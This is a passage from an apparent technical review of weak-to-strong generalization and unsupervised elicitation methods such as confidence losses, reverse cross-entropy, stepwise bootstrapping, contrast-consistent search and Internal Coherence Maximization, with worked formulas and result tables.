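They also found little relation between what is hard for models and what people consider hard. School grade, expert ratings and question length mostly correlated weakly with how hard a question was for models. In the easy-label regime, the examples that people can judge may therefore include many that are hard for the model, so human labels could cover more of the model's difficulty range than one might fear. But a supervisor who orders examples by human difficulty cannot assume that they get steadily harder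 for the model.

Earlier studies disagree about how well easy examples work, perhaps partly because of the training method. Kordi and colleagues trained models to reproduce correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares several methods on planning problems of increasing size. Training on small problems improved performance on large ones with every method except plain finetuning on answers, and reinforcement learning worked best. Transfer to the same procedure in a different representation was close to zero or negative. A supervisor may therefore do better with easy examples that resemble the hard ones in form, as small programs resemble large ones, than with easy examples from another kind of task.

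Other experiments try to add the unlabeled hard examples to training, as a classical method would. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) first trains a language model on easy problems with known answers. The model then generates pseudo-labels for harder problems, and the method adds a selection of these to the training set over repeated rounds of reinforcement learning. The easy labels guide the first rounds, but nothing outside the model confirms the pseudo-labels on the hardest problems.

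### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

Burns and colleagues drew the supervisor's and the student's examples from the same distribution, but a human supervising a superhuman model would often have to judge things unlike anything in their experience. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by training the supervisor on one kind of data and having it label another. In the first test, the supervisor learned from ordinary photographs, then labeled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur or noise. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19.

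Three other image datasets contain natural changes. In one, for example, the supervisor learned to recognize animals in pictures from some camera locations and labeled pictures from others. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ordinary photographs for comparison. RAVEN is the method Jeon and colleagues propose.

| Images | Supervisor | Student, plain finetuning | Student, RAVEN with three supervisors | Student, true labels |
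|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue samples, new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, new period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| Ordinary photographs, no change | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

Plain finetuning recovered more than half of the gap when the data did not change, but almost nothing when it did, although the student could have learned the new tasks very well from true labels. Text classification was less affected. On product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, plain finetuning recovered between 11 and 50 percent of the gap, depending on the models.

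RAVEN uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains on the examples where they all agree, then on every example, with a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions as the target. Training adjusts these weights along with the student. Without any true labels, the student usually gave the highest weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data. The first phase matters because an untrained student could otherwise fit its targets most easily by giving more weight to whichever supervisor's predictions happened to match its own poor early ones.

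This works if agreement with the student is a sign of accuracy, but Li and Cai's two situations show that it may not be. In most of the experiments, the supervisors were also copies of one model that differed only in the random start of their training. The accuracy of such copies varied much more than usual on unfamiliar data, which let the student choose among them. An error they all shared would have passed the first phase as an easy example and become part of the student's starting point.

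## Confidence and bootstrapping losses in weak-to-strong training

Of the semi-supervised ideas that Burns and colleagues applied to weak-to-strong training, the *confidence loss* had a much larger effect than the others. This term in the training loss rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80. Whether the term helps or reinforces the student's errors depends largely on what the student already predicts when the term takes effect.

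### From entropy minimization to bootstrapping

Grandvalet and Bengio's 2004 entropy penalty rewards confident predictions on unlabeled examples. In weak-to-strong training, every example has a weak label, so a confidence term competes with the label on the same example. *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) combines the two in a *bootstrapping loss*, which trains the network toward a mixture of the given label and its own prediction.

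For a yes/no question, let $w$ be the probability of "yes" according to the label and $f$ the probability according to the network. Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy

$$\mathrm{CE}(w, f) = -w \log f - (1-w)\log(1-f),$$

which is smallest when $f = w$. Let $\hat f$ be the hard version of the network's prediction, which is 1 if the network leans toward "yes" and 0 if it leans toward "no". With a weight $\alpha$ on the network's own prediction, the two versions of the loss are

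$$\text{soft: } \mathrm{CE}\big((1-\alpha)w + \alpha f,\; f\big), \qquad \text{hard: } \mathrm{CE}\big((1-\alpha)w + \alpha \hat f,\; f\big).$$

The cross-entropy of a prediction with itself is its entropy, so the soft version equals $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(w,f) + \alpha H(f)$. The entropy term is Grandvalet and Bengio's penalty applied to labeled examples. The hard version mixes the given label with a pseudo-label like Lee's.

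The entropy term and the hard pseudo-label differ most when the network's prediction is near 50 percent. The derivative of a loss with respect to the log-odds, $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$, measures how hard the loss pushes on a prediction. At 80 percent, both push toward "yes" about equally, with strengths of 0.22 for the entropy term and 0.20 for the hard pseudo-label. At 55 percent, the strengths are 0.05 and 0.45. Hard bootstrapping therefore makes a network confident in an answer much earlier.

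### The loss in weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues use the hard version. With $w$ as the weak supervisor's probability and $f$ as the student's, their loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(w, f) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat f_t, f),$$

where $\hat f_t$ is 1 if $f$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the same loss can take the form

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big((1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat f_t,\; f\big).$$

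The loss can be read as ordinary training plus a reward for confidence when written as a sum, or as ordinary training on a corrected label when written as a single term. Unlike FixMatch, which ignores predictions below 95 percent confidence, this loss turns every prediction into a pseudo-label, however uncertain the student is.

The weight $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 over the first 20 percent of training, then stays at 0.5, or at 0.75 for the largest students. The threshold adapts to each batch of training examples so that exactly half of the student's predictions lie above it.

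Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and 0.8 is above the threshold. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is

$$0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825.$$

This target is higher than the student's own prediction, so training moves the student further from its supervisor. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.65, so training pulls the student part of the way back toward the supervisor, but the target is still on the "yes" side.

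### When a disagreement lasts

Where the student ends up is easiest to work out for a threshold fixed at 0.5 and a prediction that can move independently of all others. The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds is $f$ minus the target, so the prediction moves toward the target and stops when it gets there. But the target depends on which side of the threshold the prediction is on, which gives two possible resting points:

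$$f_{\text{yes}} = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha, \qquad f_{\text{no}} = (1-\alpha)\,w .$$

For a weak label of 0.3, the student's prediction ends at either 82.5 or 7.5 percent with $\alpha = 0.75$, and at either 65 or 15 percent with $\alpha = 0.5$. It ends at the higher value if it starts above 50 percent and at the lower value if it starts below.

The "yes" resting point exists only if it lies above the threshold, which requires

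$$\alpha > \frac{0.5 - w}{1 - w}.$$

For the student's "yes" to stay above the threshold, $\alpha$ must be above 0.29 when the supervisor's label is 0.3, above 0.44 when it is 0.1, and above 0.5 when it is a hard opposing label, $w = 0$. Against that hard label, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 lets the student's "yes" fall to the threshold, while 0.75 keeps it at 75 percent. The higher weight therefore lets the largest students keep disagreeing even with a completely certain supervisor.

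The same arithmetic applies when the student is wrong. Suppose the true answer is "yes", the supervisor gives it 0.7, and the student gives it 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.75$ the target is $0.25 \times 0.7 = 0.175$, so training moves the student away from a correct label. The "no" resting point disappears only if $(1-\alpha)w$ exceeds 0.5, which is impossible when $\alpha$ is 0.5 or more. With $\alpha$ that high, no label, however certain, can move a prediction across the threshold, so the setting that protects the student from wrong labels also stops correct labels from fixing its mistakes. This is confirmation bias, and reinforcement learning methods that reward a model for certainty carry the same risk.

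This is why the warm-up matters. If the final weight is 0.75, $\alpha$ passes 0.29 after about 8 percent of training and 0.5 after 13 percent. By then, the weak labels need to have taught the student to favor the correct answer on most questions. This is plausible for a pretrained student in which the target concept is salient, because it needs few examples to identify the task. If the supervisor's errors are easier to learn than the task, the student will have learned those errors by then and will keep them.

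A real network uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question also changes its predictions on others and can push some of them across the threshold. This can correct the student's wrong answers if most of its answers to similar questions are right, but it can also overturn right answers if most are wrong.

With an entropy penalty instead, a student cannot keep disagreeing with a label of 0.3 when $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\alpha = 0.75$, it can, but only if the probability it gives its own answer starts above about 60 percent, and that probability then rises to about 90 percent. The hard pseudo-label therefore makes it easier for a student to keep disagreeing, but it also amplifies opinions that were barely better than a guess.

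### What the threshold adds

With a fixed threshold, the loss can also keep a useless student answering "yes" to everything. Suppose half the weak labels give "yes" a probability of 30 percent and the other half give it 70 percent. With $\alpha = 0.75$, this student's targets are 82.5 and 92.5 percent. Both are above 50 percent, so the student keeps answering "yes". The adaptive threshold prevents this by assigning the pseudo-label "no" to half of each batch. In a batch of four predictions at 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent, the last two get "no" even though both are above 50 percent.

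This rule gives the student a fact that the individual labels do not contain, namely that half the answers are "yes". That was true in these experiments because the researchers had balanced the datasets. Rebalancing made little difference to the confidence loss for most model pairs and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few cases. In their notes on simpler confidence losses, such as an entropy penalty, Burns and colleagues also report negative results when classes were highly imbalanced and when they did not use rebalancing.

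Setting the threshold to split each batch in half introduces some errors even when the data are balanced. A random batch of 32 examples differs from an even split by 2.2 examples on average, so about 7 percent of even a perfect student's pseudo-labels would be wrong. In batches of 16, about 10 percent would be wrong. Unequal classes cause many more errors. If one program in ten is malicious, at least 40 percent of the pseudo-labels are wrong.

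The researchers recommend estimating the proportion from the weak supervisor's predictions, but this only works if the supervisor's errors balance out. In the four-cluster example, a threshold set to match the proportion predicted by the teacher that mislabeled one whole cluster would give at least a quarter of the statements the wrong pseudo-label.

The rule also requires a small number of classes, so it doesn't apply to chess moves or written answers, which have no class proportions to enforce. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* raises the related problem that continuous outputs lack the well-separated groups that self-training often assumes.

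Burns and colleagues tried one alternative that does not depend on the batch. Their *product loss* multiplies the supervisor's and the student's probabilities for each class and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the supervisor's label is 0.3 and the student's prediction is 0.8, the products are 0.24 for "yes" and 0.14 for "no", which gives a target of about 0.63. In preliminary tests on two language tasks, the product loss consistently beat plain finetuning but did much worse than the confidence loss.

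### Results on the language tasks

On many of the 22 datasets, the confidence loss recovered nearly the whole gap even with the smallest supervisors. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain finetuning. It also helped little or hurt on some datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on true labels. The researchers tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so tuning on the largest student does not explain its result.

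They also gave the student a few weakly labeled examples in its prompt instead of finetuning it. On seven of the tasks, this worked about as well as plain finetuning for the largest students, and sometimes better. Finetuning with the confidence loss worked better than both.

The loss seems to work as intended. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. For example, if a supervisor is right on 60 percent of questions, and the student repeats 95 percent of its correct answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, they agree on 73 percent of questions and the student is right on 81 percent.

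The confidence loss also made the choice of when to stop training less important. For large gaps between supervisor and student, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by 15 points with plain finetuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss, so the student was learning fewer of the supervisor's errors late in training.

But the loss gave little protection when the supervisor's errors were very easy to copy. In the test where each question included the supervisor's label, the average PGR with the confidence loss was 4.6 percent, compared with about 80 percent on the original tasks. The resting points suggest that this happens because the student can learn to repeat the stated label during the warm-up, after which its own confident predictions match the supervisor's labels. If human judgments are as easy for superhuman models to predict, the confidence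 loss may reinforce them instead of correcting them.

### Reversing the cross-entropy

Later variants change how strongly a label pulls on a student that disagrees with it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, swap the roles of label and prediction. *Reverse cross-entropy* is

$$\mathrm{CE}(f, w) = -f \log w - (1-f)\log(1-w),$$

and *reverse KL divergence* is the same quantity minus the student's entropy $H(f)$. The table compares these losses for a weak label of 0.3 and a student that leans toward "yes", with the threshold of the confidence loss fixed at 0.5. The pull is the derivative with respect to the log-odds. Positive values move the student toward the supervisor's "no".

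| Loss | Pull at 80% | Pull at 99% | Where the student settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 65% |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 82.5% |
| Product loss | 0.17 | 0.01 | Near 0% |
| Reverse KL | 0.36 | 0.05 | 30% |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0.01 | Near 0% |

Only the confidence loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor indefinitely. The reverse losses and the product loss have very small gradients when the student is already certain, so the student may hardly change its answer in a short training run. With enough training, reverse cross-entropy moves the student to the supervisor's answer and makes it more certain of that answer than the supervisor is.

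Yao and colleagues tested the reverse losses on two datasets of human preferences between chatbot responses, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat ordinary KL in all 12 combinations of dataset, supervisor and student, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. With Pythia, a more capable model family, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12. They suggest that Pythia supervisors produce less noisy labels, so the reverse losses have less room to improve results.

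Yao and colleagues also prove that a student trained with reverse KL has a lower error than its supervisor, by at least the amount that the student and supervisor disagree. The proof assumes that training adjusts only the student's last layer, that the possible students form a convex set, and that one of them matches the truth exactly. The first two assumptions can hold for a linear model, but the probabilities of an ordinary classifier usually do not form a convex set. They also warn that reverse KL may amplify a supervisor's biases or extreme noise.

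They set $\alpha$, the weight on the confidence term, to only 0.2 because their batches were small and they wanted to limit the instability the term causes. Adding the term improved accuracy slightly, and replacing ordinary with reverse cross-entropy in the combined loss improved it further. A small effect is to be expected at this weight, because with a fixed threshold, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 can sustain disagreement only with labels between 37.5 and 50 percent, where the supervisor is close to undecided.

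### Treating uncertain labels differently

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give a theoretical reason why confidence might help. On average over data and training runs,

$$\text{student's loss} \le \text{supervisor's loss} - \mathrm{CE}(f, w) + H(f) + \varepsilon,$$

where both losses are cross-entropies with the truth. Lower entropy makes the bound smaller if the other terms stay the same. But $\varepsilon$ grows with the distance between the student's predictions and the truth, so a student can be certain, wrong and consistent with the bound. The theorem does not show that making a student more confident will improve it.

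Xu and colleagues then tested uncertain labels by moving every label toward 50 percent without changing which side it was on. Ordinary cross-entropy lost accuracy quickly, because it trains the student to be as unsure as the labels. Reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate even when the labels kept only a thousandth of their original distance from 50 percent, because it pushes the student toward the label's side until the student is certain.

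Their *confidence-adaptive cross-entropy* uses the reverse loss for the 5 to 30 percent of labels on which the supervisor is least confident and the ordinary loss for the rest. They tested it with GPT-2 and Qwen models on harmlessness and helpfulness data, in 12 combinations of dataset and models:

- The adaptive loss beat ordinary cross-entropy in all 12, by 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average. More than half of this average came from two pairs of Qwen models on the helpfulness data.
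- A fixed weighted sum of ordinary and reverse cross-entropy, a loss from earlier work on noisy labels, gained 0.7 points as well. Most of the benefit therefore does not require sorting labels by confidence.
- The original confidence loss gained 0.3 points. It beat ordinary cross-entropy on all six helpfulness pairs but on only one of the six harmlessness pairs.

This comparison may favor the three alternatives, because Xu and colleagues report the best result among several settings for each, while ordinary cross-entropy had nothing to tune. They also describe the warm-up of the confidence loss in reverse, with the weight on the weak labels starting at 0 and rising to 0.5 or 0.75. The student would then begin by reinforcing the random guesses of an untrained output layer. If the experiments followed this description, they were not a fair test of the original method.

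Results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, also cast doubt on the usual argument for reverse losses. Yao and colleagues argue that a weak supervisor's probabilities for unlikely classes are mostly noise, and that a reverse loss lets the student ignore them. But their experiments had only two classes, so there were no unlikely classes to ignore. On ImageNet, where the argument should apply best, Xu and colleagues found that reverse cross-entropy alone lowered a student's accuracy from 66.7 to 54.6 percent. Accuracy was 68.1 percent with the confidence loss and 70.0 percent with the adaptive loss.

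### Using the student's answer only where it knows

The confidence loss gives the student's own answer the same weight on every question. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to predict where that answer should replace the weak label. They have the student answer questions from a different dataset with known answers, then train it to recognize which of its answers were correct. On the new task, the student trains on its own answer if it is predicted to have at least an 80 percent chance of being right. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, which the method first adjusts slightly toward the labels of similar questions. Liu and colleagues' remedy for spurious correlations also selects examples by the student's confidence, but it keeps the teacher's labels for them.

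The table gives the PGR in percent for a Qwen student with 14 billion parameters. SciQ contains science questions, BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA contains questions that require common sense.

| Task and supervisor | Plain finetuning | Confidence loss | Product loss | Reverse KL | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 46 | 61 | 59 | 48 | 65 |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 4 | −11 | −16 | 6 | 15 |
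| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 21 | 27 | 28 | 31 | 35 |
| SciQ, Qwen 1.8B | 45 | 59 | 58 | 50 | 71 |
| BoolQ, Qwen 1.8B | 18 | 33 | 32 | 34 | 41 |
| CosmosQA, Qwen 1.8B | 21 | 21 | 36 | 31 | 45 |

The BoolQ results fit the idea that the confidence loss amplifies whatever the student has learned by the time the loss takes effect. When the GPT-2 supervisor was 65 percent accurate, the student reached 66 percent with plain finetuning but only 62 percent with the confidence loss, which is below its supervisor. With a supervisor that was 79 percent accurate, the student reached 81 percent with plain finetuning and 83 percent with the confidence loss. A supervisor without true labels could not directly tell these two cases apart.

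The selective method won every comparison, but it was the only method with true labels from another task. To separate the effect of these labels from that of selection, Lang, Huang and Li trained a student on the same labels without using the selector to choose between answers. With the Qwen supervisor, this student recovered 64, 33 and 30 percent of the gap on the three tasks, while the full method recovered 71, 41 and 45 percent, so selection itself helped.

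Adjusting labels toward those of similar questions also helped, even without the selector. It raised the PGR from 45 to 63 percent on SciQ and from 18 to 31 percent on BoolQ, but had no effect on CosmosQA. EleutherAI had little success when it replaced weak labels outright with the most common label among similar examples. The adjustment here left at least 90 percent of the weight on the weak label, which may explain the difference.

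To help supervise superhuman models, the selector needs to work on tasks unlike the one it learned from. Lang, Huang and Li measured how often it ranks a question the student answers correctly above one the student gets wrong. Random guessing would give 50 percent. A selector trained on ARC, a dataset of science questions, reached 89 percent on SciQ, another science dataset, close to the 92 percent of a selector trained on SciQ itself. On grade-school mathematics, the ARC selector reached 48 percent, no better than guessing, while one trained on that task reached 69 percent. Trusted labels can therefore teach a model to recognize what it knows on similar questions, but this skill may not extend to harder questions of a different kind.

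The original confidence loss has also had mixed results when supervisors label unfamiliar data. On the three image datasets with natural changes that Jeon and colleagues used, it recovered 2.8 percent of the gap on average, against 1.8 percent for plain finetuning. On product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, it did worse than plain finetuning for all three pairs of models. For one pair, it recovered 18 percent of the gap, against 30 percent for plain finetuning.

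### Stepwise bootstrapping

*Stepwise bootstrapping* trains a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, and does not use a bootstrapping loss despite its name. The idea of a chain comes from a long-standing proposal for aligning superhuman models, in which people would supervise a slightly superhuman model, which would then help supervise a more capable one.

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping by placing two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student. In chess, where each step used 50,000 new puzzles, the chain raised the PGR, especially for the largest students. Accuracy leveled off with plain finetuning as the gap between supervisor and student grew, but it kept rising with the chain. The chain helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

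Jeon and colleagues' results also vary by task. On the images with natural changes, stepwise bootstrapping recovered 6.7 percent of the gap on average, more than plain finetuning or the confidence loss did. On ordinary photographs, it was slightly less accurate than plain finetuning, at 65.7 percent versus 66.8 percent.

Burns and colleagues attribute the difference between their tasks to how PGR changes with the size of the gap. On chess, PGR fell as the gap grew, so several small steps avoided the low PGR of one large step. On the other tasks, PGR stayed level or rose, so there was less reason to divide the jump. But this explanation is incomplete, because a chain of models should help even if PGR is the same for every gap. Suppose four models would reach 60, 65, 70 and 75 percent accuracy with true labels, and each student recovers 10 percent of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy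 and the accuracy it would reach with true labels. A single jump from the first model to the last gives 61.5 percent. Three steps give 60.5, then 61.5, then 62.8 percent, because each student has a better supervisor than the last.

Reward modeling showed no such gain, which suggests that later students recover less than earlier ones. One possible reason is that the next model is also likely to copy the errors that survive one step. Neighboring models in a chain are similar, and Goel and colleagues found that students gain less from supervisors that resemble them. If the same holds for a chain that begins with human labels, an error the first model learns from people could pass through every later step.

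## Experiments that use no labels at all

Because errors in human labels can pass from model to model, some researchers turn to unsupervised elicitation, which uses no labels. In the four-cluster example, unlabeled statements were not enough to identify the true/false division, so these methods need another source for this information.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for it in the logic of negation. The answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), works in four steps:

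1. Write each yes/no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version is true and the other is false.
2. Run the language model on both versions and record its *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions.
4. Train a *linear probe*, a small classifier that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the version is true.

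The language model itself does not change. If the probe gives the two versions of a question the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, the loss for that question is

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2 .$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would let the probe answer 50 percent to everything, so the second term requires one of the two probabilities to be low. A probe that gives 50 percent to both versions has a loss of 0.25, one that gives 0 to both has a loss of 1, and one that gives 90 and 20 percent has a loss of 0.05.

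Without the subtraction in step 3, a probe could reach zero loss by detecting only the word "Yes". After the subtraction, both groups have the same average activations, so a linear probe gives them the same average log-odds and cannot call every "Yes" version true and every "No" version false. This helps when the correct answers are split fairly evenly between "Yes" and "No", as they were in these experiments. If nearly every correct answer were "No", the subtraction would also remove much of the difference between true and false.

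Many other labelings have a loss of zero. If the answer to each of 600 questions were picked by coin flip, a probe that reproduced those picks would satisfy both terms perfectly. CCS therefore relies on the model's activations to make truth easier for a linear probe to find than the alternatives. Another prominent feature can satisfy the loss, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed cases in which unsupervised methods found such a feature instead of knowledge.

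The loss also does not determine which of the two groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose the more accurate assignment. They point out that conjunctions could in principle resolve this. Joining a statement from each group with "and" must produce a false statement, so the group it is classified into should be the false one.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six language models. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly, with a threshold that made half the answers positive, and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on true labels. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and training on true labels.

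Truth seemed to be salient in these models. The direction along which the differences between paired activations varied most, which takes no training to find, gave 70.1 percent accuracy. A probe trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8 percent across tasks, so it did not rely only on features peculiar to reviews. CCS sometimes did well even with a single pair of statements, although this varied greatly between datasets.

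The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS was still 83.8 percent accurate. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, because correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect. The result therefore may not show that the model encoded the correct answers while giving wrong ones.

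### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), a method that searches for labels instead of a direction in the activations. ICM relies on *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. If the labels in a set all reflect one concept that the model understands, the model should be able to predict each label from the others.

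For a set $D$ of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, Wen and colleagues define the *mutual predictability* as

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big),$$

where $P$ is the pretrained model's probability for a label when the prompt contains all the other labeled examples. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

where $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions between labels and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The rules that define a contradiction are simple. For example, two different answers to one mathematical problem cannot both be correct, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

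Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether other code works. The table shows four of the 16 ways to label the four claims, with invented but plausible probabilities.

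| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Contradictory pairs | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, True, True, True | 2 | 95% | −0.21 |
| False, True, False, True | 0 | 90% | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False | 0 | 70% | −1.43 |
| True, False, False, True | 0 | 40% | −3.67 |

A language model shown three claims labeled "True" will tend to label a fourth "True" as well, whatever the claims are. Mutual predictability alone therefore favors calling everything true. The logical rules exclude this, because claims 1 and 2 contradict each other and so do claims 3 and 4. Only four of the 16 labelings obey both rules, and the correct one is the most predictable of these. The labeling in the third row is equally consistent but swaps true and false. It scores lower only because the model already associates "harmless" with honesty more than with lying.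 ICM can thus use the meanings of words to decide which group of claims to label true, which CCS does not do when it orients its probe.

The penalty for contradictions may be too weak to exclude the first row. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so the labeling loses 4 points. But it gains $0.22\alpha$ from its higher predictability, so it wins if $\alpha$ is above about 18. Wen and colleagues started with $\alpha = 50$ and found that many contradictions remained when the search only maximized the score, so ICM also removes contradictions directly.

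### How the search works

Trying every labeling is impossible for more than a few dozen examples, so ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. Choose about eight examples, label them at random, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabeled examples that share a logical rule with labeled ones are much more likely to come up.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given all the other labels.
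4. If this contradicts another label, compare the consistent ways to label the two examples and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and gradually decreases.

Under Wen and colleagues' formula for $T$, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 with a probability of 61 percent on the first step and 2 percent on the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search avoid getting stuck with a poor labeling.

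The random labels at the start mainly show the model what the task looks like. Without them, the model did little better than guessing. When the researchers labeled all the examples at the start, either at random or with the model's direct answers, the search often got stuck. Whether the first few labels were correct mattered little. On a truthfulness test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM had about the same average accuracy whether it started from random or true labels, though results varied slightly more with random ones. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

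This finding differs from Takahashi's model of self-training on two clouds, in which a first classifier worse than chance becomes almost perfectly wrong. That classifier's only information about which name belongs to which cloud came from its first labels, while a pretrained language model has other evidence about what "true" means. The finding also suggests that a few trusted seed labels would add little on a task like this one, although they could still be useful for checking the result.

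### Results on standard tasks

Once ICM has labeled a dataset, the researchers finetune the pretrained model on the labels or put as many examples as possible into its prompt. Wen and colleagues used four tasks, with Llama 3.1 models that had received no training beyond text prediction:

- **TruthfulQA.** The model judges answers to questions about which people often have misconceptions.
- **GSM8K verification.** The model judges solutions to grade-school mathematical problems. A solution counts as correct only if its final answer and its intermediate steps are right.
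- **Alpaca.** The model judges which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless. The human training labels come from one annotator per example, and the test labels from a majority vote of four.
- **Author gender.** Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model judges which the man wrote. The researchers wanted a task on which models are much better than people.

The table gives accuracy in percent. For CCS it shows the best result over all layers of the model and both orientations.

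| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | Human labels | True labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 81.9 | – | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K verification | 67.0 | 75.1 | – | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 | – | 68.0 |
| Author gender | – | 77.0 | – | 80.5 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of true labels on all three tasks that had them, and it beat crowdsourced human labels on Alpaca by 2.5 points. At predicting author gender, it reached about 80 percent accuracy, while five human annotators reached an estimated 60 percent. The human estimate comes from only 100 pairs of posts and could easily be off by five points or more, but the gap is about 20 points.

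Some of these results are less impressive than they look. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA uses the true labels, because it forces answers to the same question to share a label if and only if their true labels match. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the rule groups London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg together. A model that recognizes London as a capital will then also label the other three correctly. The leak probably doesn't fully explain ICM's result, because ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without the rule.

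Shrivastava and colleagues also noticed that the prompts in the original experiments ended with an extra space, which may have made the direct answers worse. In their tests, the large Llama model was about 75 percent accurate on author gender when asked directly, compared with roughly 65 percent in the original study. The model does have a superhuman ability, but most of it may have been available without ICM.

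They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and the original settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75 percent, then dropped to 46 percent before the search had labeled 256 examples. On author gender, it peaked at about 65 percent and fell to 60 percent. A user without true labels would not know when to stop the search. However, one of ICM's developers replicated the original findings with separate code and a different model, and another research group has used the method successfully.

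That group, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applied ICM to moral judgments with four language models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They measured accuracy as agreement with most human annotators. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments by crowdworkers, ICM's labels were at least 81 percent accurate for every model. On a second benchmark, ICM raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 67 to 96 percent on commonsense morality, but only from 49 to 60 percent on comparing how pleasant two situations are. These results show that ICM can recover widely shared opinions, which are common in pretraining text, but not whether it works on questions that people get wrong.

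### Better than random errors

ICM's labels contain mistakes, but a pretrained model might perform well despite mistakes in its examples. To test this, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped enough true labels to match the accuracy of ICM's labels. When they put each set of labels into the model's prompt, ICM's labels worked substantially better.

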